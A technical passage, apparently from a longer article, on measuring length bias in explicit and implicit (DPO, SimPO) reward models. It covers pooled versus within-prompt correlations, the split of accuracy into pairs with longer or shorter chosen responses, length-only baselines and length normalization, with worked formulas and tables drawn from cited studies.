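The shorter response has the higher reward in both prompts. But in the pooled list the ranks by length are 1, 2, 3, 4 and the ranks by reward are 2, 1, 4, 3. Every $d_i$ is 1 or −1, and

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{4 \times 15} = +0.6.$$

Four responses form six pairs. Four of them contain one answer to A and one answer to B, a comparison nobody makes when choosing an answer. In all four, the longer response has the higher reward.

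Subtracting 5.5 from both of B's rewards leaves the gap between them at 1, so no within-prompt comparison changes. But the ranks by reward become 4, 3, 2, 1, and pooled rho drops from +0.6 to −1.

Preference data can't show which version is right because they don't determine each prompt's offset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) prove in *Poolwise* that changing the offset doesn't affect pairwise accuracy. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that it also doesn't change the optimal policy when training with a KL penalty. Pooled correlation therefore depends partly on offsets that affect neither the labels nor the resulting policy.

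This also applies to DPO. Its implicit reward comes from probabilities that must sum to one, but this constraint fixes the reward's level for each prompt only across all possible responses, and the dataset contains just two of them. If training changes the log-probabilities of a pair by −5 and −20 nats, the loss is the same as if it had changed them by +10 and −5. Both rewards are $15\beta$ higher in the second case, and the extra probability is taken from unlabelled responses.

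Tu and colleagues show how the pooled figure mixes two relations. For large groups,

$$\rho_{\text{pooled}} \approx \rho_{\text{between}}\sqrt{I_\ell I_r} + \rho_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-I_\ell)(1-I_r)}.$$

Here $\rho_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between typical lengths and typical rewards across prompts, and $\rho_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation between length and reward among responses to the same prompt. $I_\ell$ and $I_r$ are roughly the shares of variation in the length and reward ranks that lie between prompts. With a between-prompt correlation of 0.8, a within-prompt correlation of −0.2, and both shares at 0.5, the pooled value is 0.3. With both shares at 0.8, it is 0.6. The formula needs a correction for groups of two, such as preference pairs. The paper includes an example in which strong and opposite correlations cancel to a pooled value of zero.

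The between-prompt share can be large. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated it for six open reward models on the validation set of HelpSteer2, a collection of responses with human ratings. The share was 0.34 to 0.64 for the models' scores and −0.01, effectively zero, for the human ratings. All six are explicit reward models, so this range may not apply to implicit rewards.

The best evidence that pooling misleads comes from Fein and colleagues, who tested a published correction for length bias on five explicit reward models, using 512 AlpacaEval prompts with 64 responses each. The correction nearly eliminated the pooled correlation, cutting its average size from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average size within prompts rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.116. For three of the five models, the correction turned a mild preference for longer responses into a preference for shorter ones.

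Another model in the same paper, a Llama 3.1 8B reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, has a pooled rho of +0.37 on the benchmark RewardBench 2, but its average within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval is −0.06. On school mathematics problems, it preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one 81.2% of the time when the correct answer was concise, but only 56.2% when a language model had padded out the same correct answer. These tests use different prompts, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, a reader who saw only the +0.37 would probably guess the wrong direction for the model's length preference in the other two tests.

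Grouping responses by topic, like grouping them by prompt, can change the correlation. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) correlates the length of 1,200 responses with a score for sycophancy (flattering or deferring to the user). This score is not a reward, but it raises the same statistical problem. The pooled rho is +0.178, while rho within individual prompt categories ranges from −0.163 to +0.548.

*PIKA* (2025), which describes a synthetic training dataset, reports both a pooled correlation and a within-prompt figure. Across 5,000 prompts with five responses each, length and reward correlate at 0.31, and the longest response receives the highest reward for 30.8% of prompts. The paper concludes that length is not the dominant factor, which seems fair, but that rate is still about one and a half times the roughly 20% expected if reward were unrelated to length.

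### Computing the within-prompt correlation

With several responses per prompt, one can compute rho separately for each prompt and average the values. A single prompt's value is noisy. If length and reward are unrelated, rho has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.58 for four responses and 0.13 for 64. Averaging over 500 prompts with four responses each reduces the standard error to about 0.026.

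With two responses per prompt, rho can only be +1 or −1. Its average is $2L - 1$, where $L$ is the longer-response rate, the share of pairs in which the longer response gets the higher reward. If $L$ is 65%, the average rho is 0.30. This average gives a length difference of 2 tokens the same weight as a difference of 200.

To account for the size of the gap, one can subtract each prompt's mean length and mean reward from the lengths and rewards of its responses, rank the centred values across all prompts, and correlate the ranks. The subtraction removes any constant added to one prompt's rewards, so the centred correlation in the example above is −1 both before and after the shift.

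It is best to report the pooled and within-prompt values side by side. Lamparth and colleagues recommend the same comparison for their own regression-based measure, because a feature with a large pooled value and a small centred one reflects differences between prompts, which the optimized policy does not act on. They think length may show this pattern, since harder prompts tend to draw longer answers.

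The pooled correlation is still useful for someone who filters a dataset by keeping every response above a fixed reward. Such a filter compares answers to different prompts, and the pooled correlation indicates whether it will favour prompts with long answers. The differences between prompts are also not always noise. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted a prompt-level average from the scores before selecting the top 30% of responses in HelpSteer, an earlier dataset of rated responses, the selected set got worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The within-prompt correlation is the relevant one for labelling new preference pairs or picking the best of several answers.

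### How the choice of score sets the baseline

Some scores change with length for arithmetical reasons, so zero is not always the right baseline for the correlation. For instance, a summed log-probability can only fall as a response gets longer. The average log-probability per token can move either way, but it often rises because the opening tokens tend to be the hardest to predict and carry less weight in a longer response.

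Suppose the reference model assigns −3 nats to each of the first 20 tokens and −0.8 to every later one. Training raises the first 20 to −2.9 and changes nothing else. The trained model scores responses of three lengths as follows.

| Score | 50 tokens | 200 tokens | 500 tokens | $\rho$ with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | −82 | −202 | −442 | −1 |
| Average log-probability | −1.64 | −1.01 | −0.88 | +1 |
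| Summed log-ratio | 2 | 2 | 2 | Undefined (all tied) |
| Mean log-ratio | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.004 | −1 |

Every row uses the same model and responses. Training raised the log-probability of each response by 2 nats regardless of length, but only the summed log-ratio reflects this. If training had instead raised the log-probability of every token by the same amount, only the mean log-ratio would have been constant across responses.

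The log-ratio cancels most of the mechanical effect because the policy's and the reference model's log-probabilities fall with length at similar rates. Meng and colleagues similarly say that DPO's reward can counteract length bias without an explicit length term. But the cancellation is only partial. The average log-ratio over the policy's own responses to a prompt is the KL divergence from the reference model, which accumulates token by token. At 0.02 nats per token, the average is 2 for a prompt with 100-token answers and 10 for one with 500-token answers. The average over the reference model's responses is negative and falls further as answers get longer. Pooled correlation can therefore be positive on one set of responses and negative on another, even if length makes no difference within any prompt.

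When the reward is average log-probability, a natural baseline is the correlation between length and reward in the model before preference training. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO left the correlation close to this baseline. A log-ratio reward has no such baseline because it is zero for every response before training.

A published "length correlation" may not use the reward the model was trained on. Meng and colleagues write that removing length normalization from SimPO produces a strong positive correlation between reward and length, but their plots show average log-likelihood against length. For ordinary SimPO, that is the training reward up to a constant. The version without normalization was trained on summed log-probability, and the DPO model in the same comparison was trained on a log-ratio, so for those two models the plots show the policy's likelihood and not the reward that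 was optimized.

### Measurement choices

Length can be measured in tokens, characters, bytes or words. An implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so mechanical effects of length depend on the scored model's own token count. Token counts are less suitable for comparing models, because different tokenizers split the same text differently. For this reason, Fein and colleagues divided log-likelihoods by bytes when they compared ten language models, and they still found significant correlations with reward when they used tokens or characters. *PIKA* reports length in characters, with about 5,000 characters corresponding to roughly 1,300 tokens in its responses. Code and many non-English languages need more tokens per character than English prose, so the response with more tokens can have fewer characters.

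Computing the reward requires deciding whether to include the end-of-text token, which a model produces to finish its response. The summed log-probability is that of the exact response only if it includes this token. Otherwise, it covers every response that begins with the same words. The choice affects the correlation with length because a policy that has learned to write more will have lowered the probability of stopping early. If training cuts the probability of stopping at the end of a short answer from 0.9 to 0.45, that token alone lowers the log-ratio by 0.69 nats.

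Truncated responses lack this token and also distort the ranks. If generation stops at 1,024 tokens, all answers that would have run longer are tied at that length. Scoring software may also cut its input, as in *Poolwise*, where the limit is 4,096 tokens. If the analyst counts length before the cut and the model computes the reward after it, the reward covers only part of the longest responses, and the relationship between length and reward flattens among them. Dropping truncated responses avoids these problems but removes the longest answers, which may be of most interest. Reporting the correlation with and without truncated responses, along with their share of the sample, lets readers judge how much they affect the result.

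Confidence intervals should come from resampling prompts rather than individual responses, because responses to the same prompt resemble each other in length and reward, and treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow. Each resample consists of as many prompts as the dataset contains, drawn with replacement, along with all the responses to each drawn prompt. The ranks and the correlation are recomputed for each of at least a thousand resamples, and the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the correlations are the ends of the 95% interval. With 500 prompts and 64 responses each, the standard error of a weak pooled correlation lies between about 0.006, its value if all 32,000 responses were independent, and about 0.045, its value if the responses to each prompt were identical.

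Resampling prompts measures uncertainty about one trained model, but uncertainty about a training method also includes variation between runs. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared training objectives, they trained each with five random seeds and resampled the seeds along with the prompts, using the same draw for every objective.

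## What do the two numbers show together that neither shows alone?

When accuracy and the within-pair correlation between length and reward are measured on the same preference pairs, together they determine how often the reward is right when the annotator chose the longer response and how often it is right when the annotator chose the shorter one.

### Deriving the split

Leave out pairs with equal lengths or equal rewards. Let $p$ be the share of pairs whose chosen response is longer, $a_1$ the accuracy on those pairs, and $a_2$ the accuracy on the pairs whose chosen response is shorter. Overall accuracy is the weighted average

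$$A = p\,a_1 + (1-p)\,a_2.$$

The reward can favour the longer response in two ways. Either the annotator chose the longer response and the reward agrees, or the annotator chose the shorter one and the reward disagrees. The longer-response rate is therefore

$$L = p\,a_1 + (1-p)(1-a_2).$$

Adding the two equations eliminates $a_2$, and subtracting them eliminates $a_1$:

$$a_1 = \frac{A + L - (1-p)}{2p}, \qquad a_2 = \frac12 + \frac{A-L}{2(1-p)}.$$

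The formula for $a_2$ implies that if $L$ is larger than $A$, the reward correctly ranks fewer than half of the pairs in which the annotator chose the shorter response.

The average within-pair correlation, whether Kendall's or Spearman's, is $2L-1$, so it gives $L$ directly. A pooled correlation does not.

The table applies the formulas to four rewards on a dataset with $p = 0.6$.

| Reward | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $A$ | $L$ | $2L-1$ |
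|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees with the annotators | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 0.20 |
| Counts tokens and nothing else | 100% | 0% | 60% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Leans on length | 90% | 40% | 70% | 78% | 0.56 |
| Equally accurate on both kinds of pair | 70% | 70% | 70% | 54% | 0.08 |

Accuracy alone cannot separate the last two rewards. Choosing the reward whose correlation is closest to zero would not identify the best one, because a reward that picks responses at random has $2L-1 = 0$, while the reward that always agrees with the annotators has a nonzero value.

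Accuracy also limits how far $L$ can be from $p$. A reward that ranks every pair correctly has $L = p$, and each misranked pair out of $N$ raises or lowers $L$ by $1/N$, so $L$ differs from $p$ by at most $1-A$. If $p$ is 60% and accuracy is 95%, $L$ must lie between 55% and 65%. At 70% accuracy, $L$ can lie anywhere between 30% and 90%, so measuring it adds much more information.

Because of this limit, high accuracy and high length dependence can occur together only when the annotators nearly always chose the longer response.

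| Accuracy | Length dependence | Example | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | $p=0.6$, $a_1=a_2=90\%$; $A=90\%$, $L=58\%$ | The reward follows the labels for reasons other than length |
| High | High | $p=0.9$, $a_1=98\%$, $a_2=20\%$; $A=90\%$, $L=96\%$ | The dataset barely separates length from quality, so the accuracy says little |
| Low | High | $p=0.6$, $a_1=95\%$, $a_2=10\%$; $A=61\%$, $L=93\%$ | The reward is mostly a measure of length |
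| Low | Low | $p=0.6$, $a_1=a_2=55\%$; $A=55\%$, $L=51\%$ | The reward has learned little, the labels are noisy, or it follows some other feature |

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of models that judge answers about images, summarizes the split in one number, the length bias $a_1 - a_2$. The average of $a_1$ and $a_2$ is the accuracy the reward would have if annotators chose the longer response exactly half the time. On this measure, a reward that only counts tokens gets 50%, whatever the value of $p$ in the original data. The reward that relies on length gets 65%, and the evenly accurate one stays at 70%.

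Changing the mix of pairs can sharply lower a judge's accuracy even though the judge stays the same. The same study changed the mix based on informativeness instead of length. In the original data, the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of pairs, and the judges' accuracy was above 65%. When the experimenters discarded pairs until that share reached 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance.

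### What a length-only baseline scores

The share $p$ is also the accuracy of always picking the longer response. Any reward can be compared with this length-only baseline, which needs no model. *RRM* (2024), a paper on training reward models to ignore irrelevant features, reports that $p$ is around 60% in its training data. But $p$ can be below one half. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) found that preferred responses were generally longer in its training data for Llama 3 and generally shorter in its data for Phi-3. If $p$ is 0.4, the baseline should be always picking the shorter response, which scores 60%.

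Average lengths are not enough to determine $p$. In *PIKA*, chosen responses average 5,343 characters and rejected ones 4,969, but a few very long chosen responses could account for that difference even if most chosen responses were shorter. The baseline can also vary with the size of the length gap. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual evaluation, found that when the gap was 40 to 100 words, model judges picked the longer answer about 60% of the time and human judges did so slightly more often. The preference weakened when the gap exceeded 100 words. Calculating $p$, $a_1$ and $a_2$ separately for each band of length gaps would show such a pattern, as would plotting reward margin against length difference, as Meng and colleagues do for SimPO.

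The best-known measurements of the baseline come from Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained explicit reward models and DPO models, mostly from Llama 7B, on three datasets. In WebGPT, people compared answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains answers from the StackExchange forums, labelled by upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses to each dialogue and was instructed to make one worse.

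| Dataset | Length-only baseline | Explicit reward model's accuracy | DPO reward accuracy | Correlation of length with explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 57% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 62% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 78% | 0.67 |

All of these rewards score above the 50% expected by chance, so they seem to have learned something. The DPO rewards beat the length-only baseline by about 1 percentage point on WebGPT, 2 on Stack and 15 on RLCD. The WebGPT test set has about 1,600 pairs, which gives an accuracy of 57% a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so the DPO reward may be no more accurate there than a token count.

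A reward can be about as accurate as a token count without following length. For example, it could get 57% both on pairs where the preferred response is longer and on pairs where it is shorter. Singhal and colleagues do not report a length correlation for the DPO rewards, so their figures are not enough to compute the accuracy on each kind of pair. They do report that DPO lengthened the models' responses on all three datasets, for example from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, which fits a reward that favours length.

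The correlations for the explicit reward models cannot be used in the formulas either, because they are averages of Pearson's $r$ over sets of eight responses that a model generated for the same prompt, while the accuracies come from the dataset's own pairs. The correlations still show a strong dependence on length, and the paper's attempts to remove that dependence help show how much of the accuracy came from length.

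### How much of the learning was length?

In one of these attempts, Singhal and colleagues balanced the training data by length. They grouped pairs by length difference into bands of 10 tokens, then discarded pairs until the chosen response was longer as often as it was shorter for each size of difference. Always picking the longer response would then score about 50% on the training data.

The results differed between datasets. On WebGPT the correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.13, and accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On Stack the correlation fell from 0.55 to −0.09, but accuracy was still 61.9%, so that model had learned something besides length. On RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, while accuracy fell from 80% to 73.1%. A training set with $p = 0.5$ therefore does not guarantee a reward that ignores length. Balancing discards data, so some of the lost accuracy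 may be due to the smaller training sets.

Another attempt kept all the data and added 25% more. In each added pair, the experimenters labelled a rejected response better than a response to a different prompt, which rewards relevance to the question. Correlations fell to 0.35 on WebGPT, 0.37 on Stack and 0.43 on RLCD. Accuracy rose by 1 point on WebGPT and 2.6 on Stack, and stayed at 80% on RLCD. Much of the original correlation was therefore unnecessary for ranking the test pairs, which neither statistic alone would have shown.

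To see why the models had learned to favour length, Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward margin on each training pair over several epochs. For most pairs the margin stayed near zero. Where it was large, the models usually favoured the longer response, both when they agreed with the annotator and when they didn't.

Training for accuracy can produce this behaviour even when the training procedure has no defect. Suppose that $p = 0.6$, and that a cue identifies the chosen response 90% of the time in half of the pairs where that response is longer and half of those where it is shorter. The remaining pairs have no usable cue except length. A reward that follows the cue where there is one, and otherwise picks the longer response, has $a_1 = 95\%$, $a_2 = 45\%$ and an overall accuracy of 75%. If it guessed at random on the pairs without the cue, both accuracies would be 70%, and overall accuracy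 would fall by 5 points. A model gains more by relying on length when a dataset's real differences in quality are harder to learn.

Singhal and colleagues used the rewards for reinforcement learning, then grouped responses from before and after training into 20-token length bands and measured how much the reward had risen within the bands. On WebGPT, the rise within bands accounted for only 2% of the total gain in reward, and the rest came from a shift to longer responses. The within-band share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

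They then replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on how close a response came to a target length. Language models acting as simulated annotators preferred the length-trained model's responses to those of the original model, before reinforcement learning, 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. With the learned reward, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%. These annotators may favour length themselves, but the longest of eight responses from the original model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, so a preference for length does not fully explain the results. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the original model discouraged padding and repetition, which left more descriptive writing as the way to add length.

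What these experiments found about particular models is now of historical interest. Their comparison with a length-only baseline is still useful, although more recent results show that beating the baseline is not enough.

### A recent example of the split

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained explicit reward models on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues and tested them on 5,000 pairs, 58% of which had a longer chosen response. The table gives their results for ordinary training and the longer-response rate calculated from the split.

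| Base model | Accuracy, all pairs | Chosen response longer ($a_1$) | Chosen response shorter ($a_2$) | Calculated $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 65% |
| Gemma2-9B | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% | 69% |

The weighted averages of $a_1$ and $a_2$ are about half a point above the reported totals, perhaps because pairs of equal length belong to neither group.

Gemma's overall accuracy is 8 points above the length-only baseline of 58%, but the model is no better than chance when the annotator chose the shorter response. It has still learned something besides length, because ranking by length alone would get all of those pairs wrong. The two models are almost equally accurate when the chosen response is longer, so Qwen's overall lead comes almost entirely from pairs in which the chosen response is shorter.

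Zhao and colleagues point out that a length-biased reward can raise its overall accuracy by doing well on the larger group. Their length-bias correction narrowed Qwen's gap between $a_1$ and $a_2$ from 24 points to 8, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. Someone who compared only overall accuracy would have concluded that the correction made the reward slightly worse.

### What should the correlation be?

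To call a correlation too high, we need some idea of the right value. Three different targets are defensible, though zero is the obvious choice. The table shows what each target requires of a reward with 70% accuracy when $p = 0.6$.

| Target | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $L$ | $2L-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correlation with length | 66.7% | 75% | 50% | 0 |
| Equal accuracy on both kinds of pair | 70% | 70% | 54% | 0.08 |
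| Longer response favoured as often as annotators chose it | 75% | 62.5% | 60% | 0.20 |

A reward with no correlation is more accurate on pairs with a shorter chosen response, because it favours longer responses less often than the annotators did. Equal accuracy requires a correlation of

$$2L-1 = (2p-1)(2A-1),$$

which approaches the annotators' own value, $2p-1$, as accuracy approaches 100%. All three targets coincide only when $p$ is one half.

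A length-reward correlation of zero would be the right target if people's preferences had nothing to do with length. Zhao and colleagues' method trains rewards towards zero correlation with a learned function of length, but in a caveat they doubt that preferences are independent of length. They note that people often prefer detailed answers, that thorough explanations tend to get higher ratings in summarization and open-ended question answering, and that users sometimes ask for long responses.

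The right sign for the correlation can also differ between datasets. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model for harmlessness, reward and length correlated at about −0.3 among responses to the same prompt. They consider this unsurprising, since a short refusal is often harmless. Raising this correlation to zero could make the reward worse at distinguishing harmless answers from harmful ones.

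Developers may also want a model to write more. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) compared two models trained on a curated dataset with a baseline model on 150 prompts. The curated models wrote about 340 words on average, against the baseline's 152. Their responses were more likely to win the more they exceeded the baseline's in length, with correlations of 0.355 and 0.245 for the two models. The paper suggests that the extra length may partly reflect the intended effect of training. That is possible, but the same correlations would appear if the judges simply liked long answers. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) acknowledges the same difficulty. In its tests, GPT-4 nearly always preferred the longer answer when the difference in word count was large, but the longer answers might have been better, and the experiment had no independent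 measure of quality.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* tries to separate legitimate from illegitimate length effects by splitting a response's judged quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability does not depend on length and covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information in the response and grows with length.

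The experiments behind this split compared variations of GPT-4's answers, with GPT-4 as the judge. Pasting the same answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and the tripled answers won less than half of their comparisons with the originals, so length alone did not raise the win rate. Asking for more detail raised it to 65.8%, and asking for brevity cut it to 16.0%. Human judges gave similar win rates, 61.6% and 10.8%. The benchmark's length-controlled win rates, 54.1% and 35.2%, were further from the human ones, so controlling for length also removed something that people valued.

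Longer answers did not always have a higher win rate. Answers averaging 146 words won 20.7% of comparisons against ordinary GPT-4 answers of about 364 words, and those averaging 708 words won 71.2%. The win rate fell to 67.0% for answers averaging 913 words.

This is good evidence that some correlation with length is appropriate, but it does not determine how much. The paper measures information mass by an entropy that itself rises with word count, and adds this entropy to a probability of acceptance without specifying their relative weights. The human judges' preferences are not a final standard either, because people can overvalue a long answer that merely looks thorough. If a dataset's annotators did so, $2p-1$ is too high a target, and a reward that matches it reproduces their bias.

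A better target is no length effect among responses of equal quality. Fein and colleagues adopt a version of this for school mathematics, where correctness is easy to check. They ask that verbosity alone not cause a reward model to prefer a wrong answer to a right one, but they do not ask for rewards to be uncorrelated with length overall. Their verbose correct answers average 477 words, compared with 171 for the concise ones.

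Preference datasets can't test this directly because length and content vary together in them, but specially constructed pairs can. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses 50 pairs in which the longer response elaborates on the shorter one without adding facts, and 25 in which a complete answer is paired with a copy cut to about 40% of its length. A judge that rewards length itself and a judge that rewards only quality should both prefer the complete answer to the truncated one, but only the first should prefer the padded answer to the original.

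Three of the judge models favoured the padded answers, with bias scores of 0.24 to 0.44, where zero means no preference. They also picked the complete answer over the truncated one in 88% to 100% of cases. The padding result is more informative because a preference for either length or quality would lead a model to pick the complete answer over the truncated one. The same pairs would also test an implicit reward, which can score any text.

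### Why a gap between the two accuracies can mislead

A lower $a_2$ does not prove that a reward is biased towards length, because pairs with a shorter chosen response may be harder. If annotators often chose the shorter response because the longer one contained a subtle factual error, a reward that could not detect such errors would do badly on those pairs even if it did not depend on length.

Label noise can have the same effect. Suppose the longer response is truly better in 65% of pairs, and 29% of labels are wrong at random. Mislabeling a pair whose longer response is better puts it in the group with a shorter chosen response. Because there are more of these pairs to mislabel, wrong labels make up 43% of that group, but only 18% of the group with a longer chosen response. A reward that always ranked the better response higher would then have $a_1 = 82\%$ and $a_2 = 57\%$, almost exactly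 the split that Zhao and colleagues found for Qwen.

The length correction provides some evidence against this innocent explanation. It reduced the share of pairs in which Qwen's reward was higher for the longer response from 65% to 57%, so it must have reversed the ranking of at least 8% of pairs. If the original rankings had all been right, each reversal would have cut the chance of agreeing with the label from 71% to 29%, and overall accuracy would have dropped by about 3 points, but it dropped by only 0.4. Testing on pairs where several independent annotators agreed would be a more direct check, because fewer of those labels should be wrong.

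Equal accuracies can mislead too, since a reward that doesn't depend on length may depend on formatting or tone instead. Suppose exactly one response in each pair contains a bulleted list, and that response is the chosen one in 70% of pairs, regardless of which response is longer. A reward that always scores the response with the list higher would have $a_1 = a_2 = 70\%$. With $p = 0.6$, its longer-response rate would be 54%, the same as for the evenly accurate reward in the first table.

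If the formulas used "contains the list" instead of "longer", this reward's accuracy would be 100% on pairs whose chosen response has the list and 0% on the others, which would expose its reliance on the list. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* names formatting and style among the biases it does not examine. Formatting is fairly easy to count, but measuring tone requires someone to label the responses first.

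## What happens to both numbers when the reward is normalized by length?

Dividing a reward by the number of tokens in the response should weaken its dependence on length. The SimPO study by Meng and colleagues tests this and reports both a reward accuracy and a length correlation. SimPO trains on the average log-probability and adds a target margin $\gamma$, the amount by which the chosen response's reward should exceed the rejected one's:

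$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{\lvert y_w\rvert}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{\lvert y_l\rvert}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right].$$

Most of the paper's analysis uses one setting, called Mistral-Base. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on a dataset of dialogues, then trained it for one epoch on the preference pairs in UltraFeedback, with $\beta = 2.0$ and $\gamma = 1.6$. With these values, the target is for the chosen response's average log-probability to be 0.8 nats per token higher than the rejected response's. For comparison, they trained the same starting model with DPO and with a version of SimPO that uses the summed log-probability.

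The table shows Spearman's correlation between average log-likelihood and length on held-out responses. It also shows the models' results on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with its own answers.

| Model | Correlation of average log-likelihood with length | Average answer length (starting model = 1) | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Close to SimPO's | 1.0 | 8.4% |
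| SimPO | 0.34 | 2.0 | 21.5% |
| DPO | 0.59 | 1.6 | 15.1% |
| SimPO without normalization | 0.82 | 2.6 | 11.9% |

Judging by the squared correlations, length accounts for roughly 12% of the variation in likelihood ranks for SimPO, 35% for DPO and 67% without normalization.

### Why summing ties likelihood to length

Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and every token starts with a log-probability of −1. The summed log-probabilities are −200 and −100, so the chosen response starts 100 nats behind. Raising every token in both responses to −0.5 halves the gap but cannot close it. Write $\bar\ell_w$ and $\bar\ell_l$ for the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. The sum ranks the chosen response higher only if

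$$\bar\ell_w > \frac{\lvert y_l\rvert}{\lvert y_w\rvert}\,\bar\ell_l.$$

If the rejected response stays at −1 per token, the chosen one has to rise above −0.5. So whenever the chosen response is longer, training on the sum pushes its per-token average above the shorter response's.

When the lengths are swapped so that the chosen response is the shorter one, it starts 100 nats ahead and the loss is already near zero, so there is almost no push in the other direction. The next table gives each pair's weight in the gradient, which measures how strongly the pair affects the first training step.

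| Training reward | Weight when the chosen response is longer | Weight when the chosen response is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability ($\beta = 0.1$, no target margin) | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |
| DPO's log-ratio | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SimPO's average log-probability ($\gamma = 1.6$) | 0.83 | 0.83 |

With the summed log-probability, the model learns almost entirely from pairs in which a long response has to become more probable per token. Across a dataset, the model therefore learns to assign higher average log-probabilities to longer text.

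DPO avoids the initial imbalance because the 100-nat deficit appears in both the policy and the reference model, so it cancels. Raising the chosen response's log-probability by even 0.01 nats per token is then enough to rank the pair correctly.

But changes made during training still add up over tokens. Meng and colleagues point out that longer responses get larger gradient updates in DPO, whereas SimPO divides each response's gradient by its length. These larger updates make long text more probable overall if the chosen response is longer in most pairs, but not by themselves, since they also push long rejected responses down harder. This may be why DPO's correlation lies between the other two.

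In the same study, Meng and colleagues plotted the reward margin on UltraFeedback's training pairs against the difference in length between the chosen and rejected responses, scoring all the models by average log-probability. SimPO's margin was positive at every length difference and larger than the starting model's. The model trained without length normalization had a negative margin when the chosen response was shorter, and Meng and colleagues conclude that it learned poorly from those pairs.

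The near-zero weight in the table explains why it would. The negative margins in the plot show that the model ranks those pairs wrongly by average log-probability, which it was not trained to improve. They don't show that its training reward, the summed log-probability, ranked them wrongly. That reward usually favours the shorter response anyway.

### What the correlations leave out

The 0.59 describes the DPO model's likelihood and not its reward, and the two can follow length in opposite directions. The policy's average log-probability is the reference model's average plus the mean log-ratio:

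$$\frac{1}{\lvert y\rvert}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{\lvert y\rvert}\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \frac{1}{\lvert y\rvert}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The reference model's average log-probability per token already correlates with length about as strongly as SimPO's does, but DPO's reward subtracts out the reference model's contribution. Suppose three responses of 100, 200 and 400 tokens have reference averages of −1.3, −1.1 and −1.0, and DPO raises their total log-probabilities by 3, 2 and 1 nats. The policy's averages are then about −1.27, −1.09 and −1.00, which have a rank correlation of +1 with length, while DPO's reward has a rank correlation of −1.

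Lamparth and colleagues, citing measurements by Park and colleagues, say DPO's reward correlates only weakly with length on preference data like its training data. So the drop from 0.59 to 0.34 shows that the SimPO-trained model's likelihoods depend less on length than the DPO-trained model's, but not that SimPO's reward depends less on length than DPO's.

The correlations also don't predict how much the models write. SimPO and the starting model have similar correlations, yet SimPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 are twice as long. In a footnote, Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation does not fully reflect generation length, and say that DPO's responses are about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter. "Slightly" understates the difference in this setting, where SimPO's answers are 26% longer than DPO's. In the paper's three other settings, SimPO's answers are 21% longer, 13% longer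 and 3% shorter than DPO's.

The mismatch arises partly because a model's answer length depends on when it produces the end-of-text token. This token is only one of hundreds in the average, so training can change when the model stops by a lot while barely changing the correlation on existing text.

Meng and colleagues say that SimPO's length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw win rate, and they offer this as stronger evidence that SimPO doesn't exploit length. This holds in three of the four settings. In the fourth, which starts from an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, the length-controlled win rate is 32.1%, below the raw win rate of 34.8%.

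### Does normalization raise reward accuracy?

On the held-out UltraFeedback pairs, SimPO's reward accuracy was consistently higher than DPO's. Meng and colleagues take this as a sign that SimPO's reward generalizes better. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate length normalization, because SimPO also drops the reference model and adds a target margin $\gamma$. The margin alone could account for some of the lead, since accuracy rose with $\gamma$ in the same paper. The comparison also leaves out SimPO without normalization, which is needed to measure the effect of dividing by length.

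SimPO's reward also ranks some pairs correctly before training, when it is just the starting model's average log-probability, whereas DPO's reward starts with every pair tied. Comparing SimPO's accuracy before and after training would show how much training added.

These numbers can't be used to work out either model's accuracy separately for pairs where the chosen response is longer and pairs where it is shorter. DPO's accuracy and correlation are calculated from different scores, and SimPO's correlation is pooled across prompts.

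### How much does normalization help the finished model?

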